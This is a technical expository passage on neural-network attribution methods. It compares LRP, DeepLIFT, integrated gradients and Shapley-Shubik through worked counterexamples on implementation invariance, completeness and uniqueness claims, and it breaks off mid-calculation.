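Springenberg and colleagues deliberately dropped negative scores in guided backpropagation because they wanted a picture of only what excites a unit, not what inhibits it. Neither they nor Zeiler and Fergus, who designed deconvolution, meant their method to divide an output among the inputs. The counterexample counts against using such pictures as attributions.

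### How LRP and DeepLIFT share out a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from the output instead of its derivative. Their method, LRP, redistributes the output backward, layer by layer, ideally keeping the total the same, which they compare to a conservation law. The amount assigned to each unit is its relevance, R.

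Suppose that unit j computes the weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ and then applies a ReLU. Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, and bⱼ is a constant, the bias. The basic LRP rule for one layer is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

In LRP, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they contribute to its weighted sum. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and the two units below it contribute 6 and 2, they receive 3 and 1. If they contribute 6 and −2, they receive 6 and −2. The ReLU passes relevance on unchanged. In practice, implementations add a small number ε to the magnitude of the weighted sum before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero.

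With this rule the shares add up to 1, so the bias gets nothing. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) use this version in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, the paper that Sundararajan and colleagues cite for LRP. Bach and colleagues also describe a version in which the bias gets some of the relevance, along with rules that treat positive and negative inputs separately.

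DeepLIFT works with changes from a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, point out that an inactive ReLU can carry information. In their example, moving two features from 0 to −1 switches off a ReLU whose activity at the baseline was 2, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is zero because the ReLU is off, even though switching it off lowered the output. DeepLIFT assigns a third of the fall to one feature and two thirds to the other.

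The method runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records the change Δ in every unit. It then computes multipliers, which state how much change in the output it credits to each unit of change in a quantity. They play the role of partial derivatives:

- In a weighted sum, the multiplier of each term is its weight.
- At a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δa/Δz, the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input.
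- Along a route through the network, the multipliers multiply. If several routes lead from a feature to the output, their products add up.

A feature's contribution is its total multiplier times its change, Δxᵢ. In terms of contributions C, the rule for one layer is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼΔaᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼΔaₖ) · Cⱼ.

This is the LRP rule with each activity replaced by its change from the baseline. The bias cancels because it is the same at the baseline and at the input.

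DeepLIFT gives the right answer in the saturation example. As x goes from 0 to 2, 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, its ReLU goes from 1 to 0, and the output goes from 0 to 1. The multipliers for these steps are −1, ½ and −1, and their product is ½. Since x changed by 2, its contribution is ½ × 2 = 1. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity(a) in all networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs, because the contributions add up to the change in the output and unchanged features get zero.

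Sundararajan and colleagues say that both LRP and DeepLIFT use a baseline to address the sensitivity problem. But the basic LRP rule uses only the activations at the input, and it fails this example. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so it contributes 0 to the final sum and receives no relevance to pass on to x. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper had already reported that LRP gives an inactive ReLU no importance.

### Implementation invariance and the chain rule

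Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same attributions for functionally equivalent networks, which compute the same function even if their internal structures differ.

Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for implementation invariance. First, attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and this definition does not involve how the network is built. Second, a network often has more parameters than it needs, so several settings of the parameters can produce the same function, and the random starting point may determine which setting training reaches. If attributions depended on the setting, they could differ between two networks that behave identically.

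The first reason will persuade anyone who wants to explain the network's input-output behaviour. It is less persuasive to someone who wants to know how the network computes its output, since two equivalent networks can compute it differently.

How often this problem arises in practice depends on the kind of redundancy. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the function nor the LRP and DeepLIFT attributions, because the factors of 2 and ½ cancel. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change them either. LRP and DeepLIFT break implementation invariance only when two equivalent networks differ by more than such superficial changes.

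Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also break implementation invariance, as the 2016 forerunner noted. The expressions 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x − ReLU(x − 1) define the same saturating function. At x = ½, both methods give x a score of 0 in the first form, where the only route to the output has a negative weight, and a score of 1 in the second, where x also reaches the output directly.

Gradients are invariant, since the derivative is a property of the function. If a network computes F from x through an intermediate quantity h, the chain rule states that

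dF/dx = (dF/dh) · (dh/dx).

The left side does not contain h, so the right side must have the same value for every choice of h. With several inputs and intermediate quantities, the chain rule sums such products over all routes, and the result still depends only on F. Integrated gradients has the same invariance because it only averages gradients.

DeepLIFT and LRP replace the derivatives with ratios of finite differences and combine them as if the chain rule still held. The 2017 paper states that it does not hold in general, but supports this with an incorrect formula, in which ΔF/Δx differs from (ΔF/Δh) · (Δh/Δx). The Δh terms cancel, so the two sides are equal unless a denominator is zero, which is why DeepLIFT's calculation for s(x) was correct. The chain rule fails for finite differences when a unit has several inputs, because the multipliers can then depend on how the network divides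 the calculation into steps.

### One function, two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues' counterexample pairs the network f from above with a second network, g:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The only difference is where the network subtracts 1 from x₁, which is after the inner ReLU in f and before it in g. The two networks are equal everywhere:

- If x₁ ≥ 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the outer ReLU gets the same input in both networks.
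- If x₁ < 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative and ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0. Subtracting ReLU(x₂), which is never negative, cannot make either of them positive, so f = g = 0.

The input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1.

On the straight line (3t, t), both networks output ReLU(2t − 1). Both partial derivatives are zero until t = ½, then 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. For both networks, integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a credit of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ a credit of 1 × (−½) = −0.5.

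**DeepLIFT.** The Rescale rule needs the change in each quantity. In f, the changes are:

| Quantity in f | At (0, 0) | At (3, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| f = ReLU(h) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inner ReLUs have multipliers 3/3 = 1 and 1/1 = 1, the weights are 1 and −1, and the outer ReLU has multiplier 1/2. The contributions are

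x₁: 3 × 1 × 1 × ½ = 1.5

x₂: 1 × 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5.

In g, the changes are:

| Quantity in g | At (0, 0) | At (3, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g = ReLU(k) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Now the inner ReLU on x₁ has multiplier 2/3, and the outer ReLU has multiplier 1. The contributions are

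x₁: 3 × ⅔ × 1 × 1 = 2

x₂: 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1.

LRP gives the output a relevance of 1. In f, the inner ReLUs contribute 3 and −1 to h. Without the bias these add up to 2, so the attributions are (3/2, −1/2). In g, the inner ReLUs contribute 2 and −1 to k, which add up to 1, so their shares are 2 and −1. Apart from the bias, x₁ is the only input to the term x₁ − 1, so it gets the full 2, and the attributions are (2, −1).

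| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP (no relevance to biases) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

These values are from Sundararajan and colleagues. Each pair adds up to 1, so checking for completeness does not reveal the problem. LRP and DeepLIFT agree here because every ReLU outputs 0 at the baseline, so its change from the baseline equals its activation. If LRP assigns a share of the relevance to the bias, it gives (3, −1) for both networks, the same as gradient times input. The LRP half of the counterexample therefore depends on which version of the rule is used.

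The attributions differ because f and g subtract the threshold of 1 at different points. Together, x₁ and x₂ raise the weighted sum by 3 − 1 = 2, but the output rises by only 1 because the threshold cancels part of the increase. In f, this happens at the outer ReLU, which both features share, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. In g, it happens at a ReLU that only x₁ passes through, so DeepLIFT deducts the full 1 from x₁'s contribution.

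Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the underlying problem in terms of averages. The Rescale multiplier Δa/Δz is the average slope of a ReLU between its two end values. DeepLIFT multiplies these averages together, whereas IG multiplies the slopes at each point of the line and then averages the products, so the two results can differ.

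They do agree in f, where h rises steadily from −1 to 1 and its ReLU is on for half of the path. In g, k starts at 0, falls to −⅓ while x₁ is below its threshold, and then rises to 1, and its ReLU is also on for half of the path. But the Rescale rule uses only k's end values, 0 and 1. The ReLU's slope between those values is always 1, so the rule ignores the part of the path where k is negative.

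### DeepLIFT's case against gradients and integrated gradients

Shrikumar and colleagues published their revised version of DeepLIFT in the same year, with their own examples of how other methods fail, including saturation and jumps in the gradient. ReLU(x − 10) with baseline 0 shows the second problem. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input attributes 10.01 to x, and the bias must receive −10 for the attributions to sum to the output. At x = 9.99, gradient times input attributes 0 to x. DeepLIFT attributes 0.01 to x at the first point and 0 at the second, so its attribution grows continuously, as the output does.

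Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients also solves the saturation and jump problems. They object first that it takes more computation, since an accurate integral requires many gradient evaluations and DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Their main objection is that integrated gradients can give misleading attributions to features that work together.

Their example is the minimum of two numbers, which a network can compute as

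min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line (t, 3t), so IG gives it all the credit. The Rescale rule gives the same answer, (1, 0), because the ReLU is at 0 at both ends. Yet the output would have stayed at 0 if either feature had stayed at 0. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to hide that both features matter.

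They therefore proposed a second rule for ReLUs, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately. Let z₀ be the ReLU's input at the baseline, Δ⁺ the sum of all the positive changes that reach it, and Δ⁻ the sum of all the negative ones. The positive changes get

½[ReLU(z₀ + Δ⁺) − ReLU(z₀)] + ½[ReLU(z₀ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − ReLU(z₀ + Δ⁻)],

and the negative changes get the same expression with Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ swapped. This is the Shapley-Shubik method with two parties, one for all the positive changes and one for all the negative ones. Within each group, the units share the credit in proportion to their changes.

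For the minimum, z₀ = 0, Δ⁺ = 1 and Δ⁻ = −3. The positive change gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = ½, and the negative change gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −½. The network subtracts the ReLU from x₁, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ gets −(−½) = ½.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at the same input and are less troubled by it. They note that IG gives all the credit to x₁, which they call the critical variable, while Shapley-Shubik gives each feature ½, and they consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Both answers are defensible. Raising x₁ slightly from 1 raises the output, while changing x₂ slightly from 3 has no effect, but the output could not have risen at all if x₂ had stayed at 0. Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance cannot be used to choose between the two methods, because both satisfy them.

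RevealCancel also passes the two-network test. In f, z₀ = −1, Δ⁺ = 3 and Δ⁻ = −1 at the outer ReLU, so the positive change gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 and the negative one gets −0.5. In g, z₀ = 0, Δ⁺ = 2 and Δ⁻ = −1, which gives the same two numbers. The 2017 counterexample therefore does not work against this version of DeepLIFT, but a different pair of networks does:

p = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1)

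q = ReLU(ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1)

The networks p and q compute the same function because ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁) = ReLU(x₁). At (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the output is 2. In p, the changes are all positive and total 3, so each unit of change gets ⅔ and the attributions are about (1.33, 0.67). In q, the positive changes are 4 and 1 and the negative change is −2. RevealCancel assigns 3 to the positive changes, or 0.6 per unit, and −1 to the negative change, or 0.5 per unit. x₁ therefore gets 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, and x₂ gets 0.6. Because these attributions differ from those in p, RevealCancel is not implementation invariant either.

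A further concern applies to every complete method, including DeepLIFT, when the output is a probability. Once the probability is close to 1, more evidence can barely raise it, so the features share a nearly fixed total. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, applied to x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0). At (100, 0), the output has risen from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is practically the same, but each feature gets only 0.25, although x₁ has not changed. They recommend explaining the sum before the sigmoid, where x₁ gets 100 in both cases.

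They also compared the methods experimentally, first on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used each attribution method to choose up to 20% of the pixels to erase, trying to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. RevealCancel shifted the network's scores towards the target digit more than the other methods did, and replacing it with the Rescale rule made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, which suggests that saturation and jumps matter little on this data. They computed integrated gradients with only 5 or 10 steps, but the two gave similar results, so more steps would probably not have changed much. As with any deletion test, some of the effect may come from the unnatural images that erasing creates.

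The second experiment used artificial DNA sequences, 200 letters long, in which the researchers planted two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both were present, which, like the minimum, depends on both inputs at once. IG, gradient times input and the Rescale rule gave zero or negative credit to a clear TAL1 pattern in some sequences that contained both. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, the last stage of the network, corrected these misses.

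Using RevealCancel in every layer added noise, however. The cleanest results came from using it in the fully connected layer and the Rescale rule in the earlier, convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for short patterns. Shrikumar and colleagues think the Rescale rule works better there because it gives no credit to the inputs of a pattern detector that does not fire, and those inputs may be only noise.

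## The two uniqueness claims of 2017

The gradient, LRP and DeepLIFT each break sensitivity(a) or implementation invariance, but many methods satisfy both, including some crude ones. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that integrated gradients "certainly isn't the unique method" to do so. One crude rule returns each feature in turn to its baseline value and assigns it the resulting fall in output. Another splits the change in output equally among all the features. Both rules satisfy implementation invariance because they use only the function. They also satisfy sensitivity(a), because if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, both rules give that feature nonzero credit.

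Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added further axioms and claimed that only path methods satisfy the longer list. They then argued that the straight line is "somehow canonical" among the paths.

### Step one: only path methods satisfy four axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They present dummy as the natural complement to sensitivity(a), and linearity as a way to preserve any linear structure in the network. They suggest that completeness matters most when people use the network's score as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums.

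Each of the last three axioms does some work, because a method can satisfy the other two and still break it. All the rules in this table are implementation invariant:

| Rule | Dummy | Linearity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit each feature with the fall in output when it alone returns to baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Split the change in output equally among all features | No | Yes | Yes |
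| Move the features one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest effect on its own | Yes | No | Yes |

The third rule follows a path that depends on the function, which breaks linearity. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the rule moves x₁ first for x₁ + x₁x₂ and gives (1, 1). For 2x₂ it gives (0, 2). Linearity would require (1, 3) for the sum of the two functions, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂, but the rule moves x₂ first for this function and gives (2, 2). A path method in the sense of Proposition 2 must use a path that doesn't depend on F.

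Sundararajan and colleagues did not prove the proposition. They labelled it as Theorem 1 of Friedman's 2004 paper on cost sharing and sent readers there for the proof and the formal definitions. Their own support for it is a short remark, which makes three points:

- Economists already used path integrals of gradients, including the straight-line one, to share costs.
- The proposition carries over because a cost-sharing problem is mathematically an attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero.
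- Implementation invariance is implicit in cost sharing, because economists work directly with the cost function.

The fixed baseline is not a serious obstacle, because measuring each feature from the baseline and subtracting F(x′) from the output makes any attribution problem start at zero with an output of zero. But the remark compares only the two problems, not the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers costs that never fall and shares that are never negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed in 2022 that this gap makes the proposition false as stated.

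The wording also differs. Friedman's theorem represents cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods, whereas the 2017 definition of a path method uses one path. If Proposition 2 is about single paths, the Shapley-Shubik method already contradicts it. That method satisfies all four axioms, and at (1, 1) it gives each feature ½ for x₁x₂, for x₁²x₂ and for x₁x₂². No single monotone path can do this:

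1. The credit to x₂ is ∫x₁ dx₂ for x₁x₂ and ∫x₁² dx₂ for x₁²x₂. Since x₁ lies between 0 and 1, these can be equal only if x₁ is 0 or 1 whenever x₂ moves.
2. By the same reasoning, equal credits for x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² require x₂ to be 0 or 1 whenever x₁ moves.
3. The path must then run along the edges of the unit square, and on such a path one feature gets all the credit for x₁x₂.

Lundstrom and colleagues therefore read "path methods" in the proposition as ensembles of monotone paths.

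### Step two: only the straight line preserves symmetry

In a 2016 precursor, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the integral for an arbitrary smooth path and called all such integrals "integrated gradients". In their 2017 paper, they reserved the name for the straight-line path, which they preferred because it is the simplest to define and because it preserves symmetry.

Two features are symmetric with respect to F if swapping their values never changes the output. An attribution method is symmetry-preserving if it gives two symmetric features equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic model, Sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ + …), at an input where x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline where x₁ = x₂ = 0. The two features play the same role in the model and both change from 0 to 1, so it would be odd to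 give them different attributions.

With only two features, the output of this model rises from 0.5 to about 0.881. The straight line gives each feature 0.190. The curve (t, t²) gives x₁ about 0.203 and x₂ about 0.178, so the curve is not symmetry-preserving.

According to Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper, integrated gradients is the only symmetry-preserving path method. The straight line preserves symmetry because two features with the same starting value and the same final value are equal at every point along it. At such points, a function symmetric in the two features has the same partial derivative with respect to both, so the two integrals are equal.

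Showing that every other path fails is harder. Because the path cannot depend on the function, one symmetric function with unequal credits is enough to rule a path out. F = x₁x₂ works for many paths because x₁'s credit is the area under the path in the unit square and x₂'s is the area above it. If x₁ is greater than x₂ everywhere between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the path stays below the diagonal, and x₁'s credit is less than half the total.

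A path that crosses the diagonal can escape this test. Suppose that it runs in straight pieces from (0, 0) through (0.4, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9) to (1, 1). It is below the diagonal in the first half and equally far above it in the second, so the areas balance and each feature gets ½. The proof therefore uses a function that varies only while one feature is ahead. Lerma and Lucas build it as a product of two one-variable functions, which avoids an inconsistency in the original definition. With a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, the argument runs as follows:

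1. If the path is not the straight line, two features must have different values at some moment. Call the one that is ahead x₁ and the other x₂.
2. Take the longest period around that moment during which x₁ stays ahead. The two features are equal when it begins, at some value a, and equal again when it ends, at some value b.
3. Let c(x) be 0 for x below a, x − a for x between a and b, and b − a for x above b. The function F = c(x₁)c(x₂) is symmetric.
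4. Before this period both features are at or below a, and afterwards both are at or above b. F is constant at those times and neither feature gets any credit.
5. During the period, F behaves like a product on the smaller square from (a, a) to (b, b), and the path stays below that square's diagonal. The area under the path is smaller than the area above it, so x₁ gets less credit than x₂.

For the zigzag path, a = 0 and b = 0.5. The output of F rises from 0 to 0.25, of which x₁ gets 0.05 and x₂ gets 0.20.

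The proof covers only cases where the features all equal one another at the baseline and also at the input. It does not constrain the path when features start or finish at different values, and Lerma and Lucas used this freedom in 2021 to construct other symmetry-preserving path methods.

### The exception for averages over paths

Theorem 1 distinguishes integrated gradients only from other single-path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues note in a remark that other methods satisfy all the same axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed. Their main example is Shapley-Shubik, which averages over all n! orderings of n features. It is also the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods.

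To show that the two methods can disagree, they use min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the example for which integrated gradients gives (1, 0). For Shapley-Shubik there are two orders:

- If x₁ moves first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ moves. x₂ gets the whole increase, for credits of (0, 1).
- If x₂ moves first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₁ moves, for credits of (1, 0).

The average is (½, ½). The symmetry axiom does not apply here, even though the function is symmetric, because the inputs 1 and 3 are different. Each method gives the same answer at (1, 1.01) and (1, 1000) as at (1, 3). Once x₂ falls below x₁, integrated gradients switches all the credit to x₂, while Shapley-Shubik still splits it equally.

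Sundararajan and colleagues object to Shapley-Shubik on practical grounds, mainly the amount of computation it needs. If each pixel counts as one feature, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000! ways, a number with 35,660 digits. Sampling a few orders at random does not help enough, because even one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, one after each pixel changes. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations in total.

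Exact computation takes fewer evaluations than n! suggests, because different orders pass through the same 2ⁿ mixtures of input and baseline values. That is still far too many for an image, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, or about a million evaluations. They also note that with M randomly sampled orders, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/M, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

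The argument about computation does not apply to small problems. A model with eight features has 2⁸ = 256 mixtures to evaluate, which is within the range of evaluations that integrated gradients needs. The argument also does not rule out every average over paths. With two features, averaging the curve (t, t²) with its mirror image (t², t) preserves symmetry and takes only twice the computation of one path. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), this average gives (0.65, 0.35), while integrated gradients gives (0.667, 0.333).

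The other objection concerns the inputs at which each method evaluates the network. With a black baseline, Shapley-Shubik uses pictures in which some pixels have their full brightness and the rest are black. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that some of these mixtures are so unlike the training data that they distort the attributions. The straight line instead passes through dimmed copies of the whole picture. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, so the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) that Shapley-Shubik uses never occur, whereas every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has equal coordinates. But this advantage depends on the data, and a dimmed photograph may also be unlike anything in the training set.

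The choice may matter less on small tables of data than the minimum example suggests. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated data points and compared the two methods on a random sample of inputs. One target function was a sum of one-feature terms, for which the methods agree exactly. The methods differed slightly on the trained network because it only approximated that function. Another target had eight features and included the terms max(x₅, x₆) and |x₇ + x₈|, on which the methods disagree. Feng and colleagues judged that the differences were not excessively big in either case. They recommend Shapley-Shubik as the more general choice because it also works for decision-tree models, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

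### What the claims say and how others reported them

Proposition 2 and Theorem 1 do not together establish that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the four axioms and preserves symmetry, because "path method" has to include averages over paths in the first and exclude them in the second. The axioms alone do not justify the restriction to single paths, which rests on the practical objections to Shapley-Shubik. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same restriction on similar grounds, observing that an ensemble of one path requires the least computation.

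So even if both claims were correct, they would show only that integrated gradients is the one symmetry-preserving method among those that use a single path chosen without regard to the function. Some later summaries claimed much more. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reported that integrated gradients had been shown to be "the only method that satisfies certain desirable axioms", and named sensitivity and implementation invariance among them. That description omits the restriction to single paths and the exception for Shapley-Shubik.

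Researchers who design new paths tend to cite the first step instead, since it favours path methods in general. *IG2* (2024) introduces its own path by recalling that earlier work had claimed that only path methods have certain desirable properties. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) relies on the safer converse, that path methods satisfy the 2017 axioms with the possible exception of symmetry. However, it describes sensitivity as a guarantee that every feature the model depends on gets a nonzero attribution. Integrated gradients does not guarantee this. For example, the minimum function depends on x₂, but x₂ gets zero attribution at (1, 3).

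In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still wrote that the axioms single out integrated gradients, but only within the classes of methods that the theorems consider. They warned that each theorem fixes its class in advance.

Sundararajan himself later made a case for the main rival, Shapley-Shubik. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) applied it to machine-learning models under the name Baseline Shapley and supported it with a uniqueness result. They also criticised how others had used Shapley's original theorem. The theorem singles out one division of the total once someone has specified what the model would output with only some of the features present. But researchers specify this in different ways and get very different attributions, which in their view makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

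## The violations by LRP and DeepLIFT re-examined, 2018 to 2026

The 2017 counterexample consists of two networks, f and g, that compute the same function but get different attributions from LRP and DeepLIFT. Both methods have several rules, and LRP now has many. Whether a rule violates implementation invariance, and how badly, depends on how it handles biases, negative contributions and products.

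### Gradients with a changed slope

Backpropagation computes a partial derivative by multiplying the weights and slopes along each route from a feature to the output, then adding up the products. Ancona and colleagues proved that one LRP rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule do the same but replace the slope at each nonlinearity with a different number. In this table, σ is the nonlinearity (a ReLU, for example), z is its input, and z′ is that input's value at the baseline.

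| Method | Number used at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | σ′(z), the slope | by xᵢ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | σ(z)/z | by xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′) | by xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

The proof leaves out the small number ε in the epsilon rule. Ancona and colleagues use the version of the rule that assigns each bias a share of the relevance. Unit j, with weighted sum zⱼ including the bias, passes the fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ of its relevance to unit i below it.

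The proof works down through the layers. Suppose that unit j's relevance equals its activity aⱼ times some number mⱼ. Unit i then receives

(aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) · aⱼmⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · mⱼ.

This is the product of unit i's activity, a weight, the ratio σ(zⱼ)/zⱼ and mⱼ. Summing it over all the units above unit i gives aᵢ times a number mᵢ, so the same form holds one layer down. The form holds at the output, where the relevance is the output itself and m = 1, so it also holds at the features.

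For a ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which equals the ReLU's slope. LRP with the epsilon rule therefore gives the same attributions as gradient times input in a ReLU network. Gradient times input depends only on the function the network computes, so this version of LRP is implementation invariant in such networks.

### What the epsilon rule gives for f and g

At the input (3, 1), both f and g output 1. The epsilon rule divides this as follows:

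- In f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the outer ReLU's input is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The relevance of 1 splits into 3 for x₁, −1 for the bias and −1 for x₂.
- In g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), the outer ReLU's input is 2 − 1 = 1, so the inner ReLUs get 2 and −1. The first of these has the input 3 − 1 = 2, so its relevance of 2 splits into 3 for x₁ and −1 for the bias.

Both networks get (3, −1), so invariance holds. But these attributions add up to 2 and the output is 1, so completeness fails.

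LRP's developers do not see this as a loss. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) note that Bach and colleagues counted each bias as an extra unit with its own relevance, which makes the total 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. This is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to divide the whole output among the features.

Excluding the biases restores completeness but violates implementation invariance again, because the ratio at each ReLU is then aⱼ/(zⱼ − bⱼ), which depends on where the network adds its constants. The 2017 criticism is therefore correct for this version of LRP. The version that includes the biases breaks completeness and, like gradient times input, sensitivity(a).

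The epsilon rule's invariance does not extend to other nonlinearities. The sigmoid function can also be written as ½ + ½ tanh(x/2), using tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero. At x = 0.01, both forms output 0.5025. If a network applies the sigmoid directly, the rule assigns all 0.5025 to x, the sigmoid's only input. If the network uses the tanh form, the rule assigns 0.5 to the bias of ½ and only 0.0025 to x.

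This example also explains why the epsilon rule failed in digit classifiers that used sigmoids. At z = 0.01, the ratio σ(z)/z for a sigmoid is about 50, although its slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule concentrated its attributions on a few pixels in these classifiers and produced no meaningful maps.

### When the methods agree

All of these methods agree in a linear model, because it has no nonlinearities for them to treat differently. They also agree in ReLU networks without biases.

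Doubling the input of such a network doubles every weighted sum in the first layer. Since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), the doubling carries through each layer to the output. More generally, F(ax) = aF(x) for every positive number a. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

a · ∂F/∂xᵢ(ax) = a · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x),

so the gradient is the same at every point between zero and x. Averaging it along that line changes nothing, and with a zero baseline

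IGᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(tx) dt = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).

Integrated gradients and the epsilon rule are then both the same as gradient times input. So is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, because without biases every unit is at zero when the input is zero, and the rule's ratio (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′) becomes σ(z)/z. All four methods coincide wherever the derivative exists, and all are complete.

For example, removing the threshold from f leaves ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)), which outputs 2 at (3, 1). All four methods give (3, −1), which now sums to the output. The minimum function x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) also has no biases, which is why integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both gave (1, 0) for it. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, gave (½, ½) instead.

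*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this result to compute integrated gradients with a single gradient computation. Setting the biases in every layer to zero gives an ordinary network the scaling property, provided that its activation and pooling functions also have it. In the paper's experiments, removing the biases reduced accuracy only marginally and greatly reduced the difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

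Removing the biases changes the function, so this method builds networks that are easier to explain but does not explain an existing network. It also rules out some functions. If a network satisfies F(2x) = 2F(x), its output cannot level off as a picture gets brighter, so it cannot compute the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

For networks with biases, the agreement is only approximate. Ancona and colleagues tested it by removing random sets of features and measuring how well the sum of their attributions tracked the change in output. They used a hundred sets of each size on about a thousand inputs per dataset, with networks that classified digits, photographs and film reviews. DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation to integrated gradients, and much faster. The exception was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and uses multiplication to control how much information it carries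 forward.

### Where DeepLIFT loses completeness

Multiplication is a problem for DeepLIFT because the Rescale rule applies only to nonlinearities with a single input. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the function

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂),

treating the product in the usual way for gradients. At (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the calculation goes as follows:

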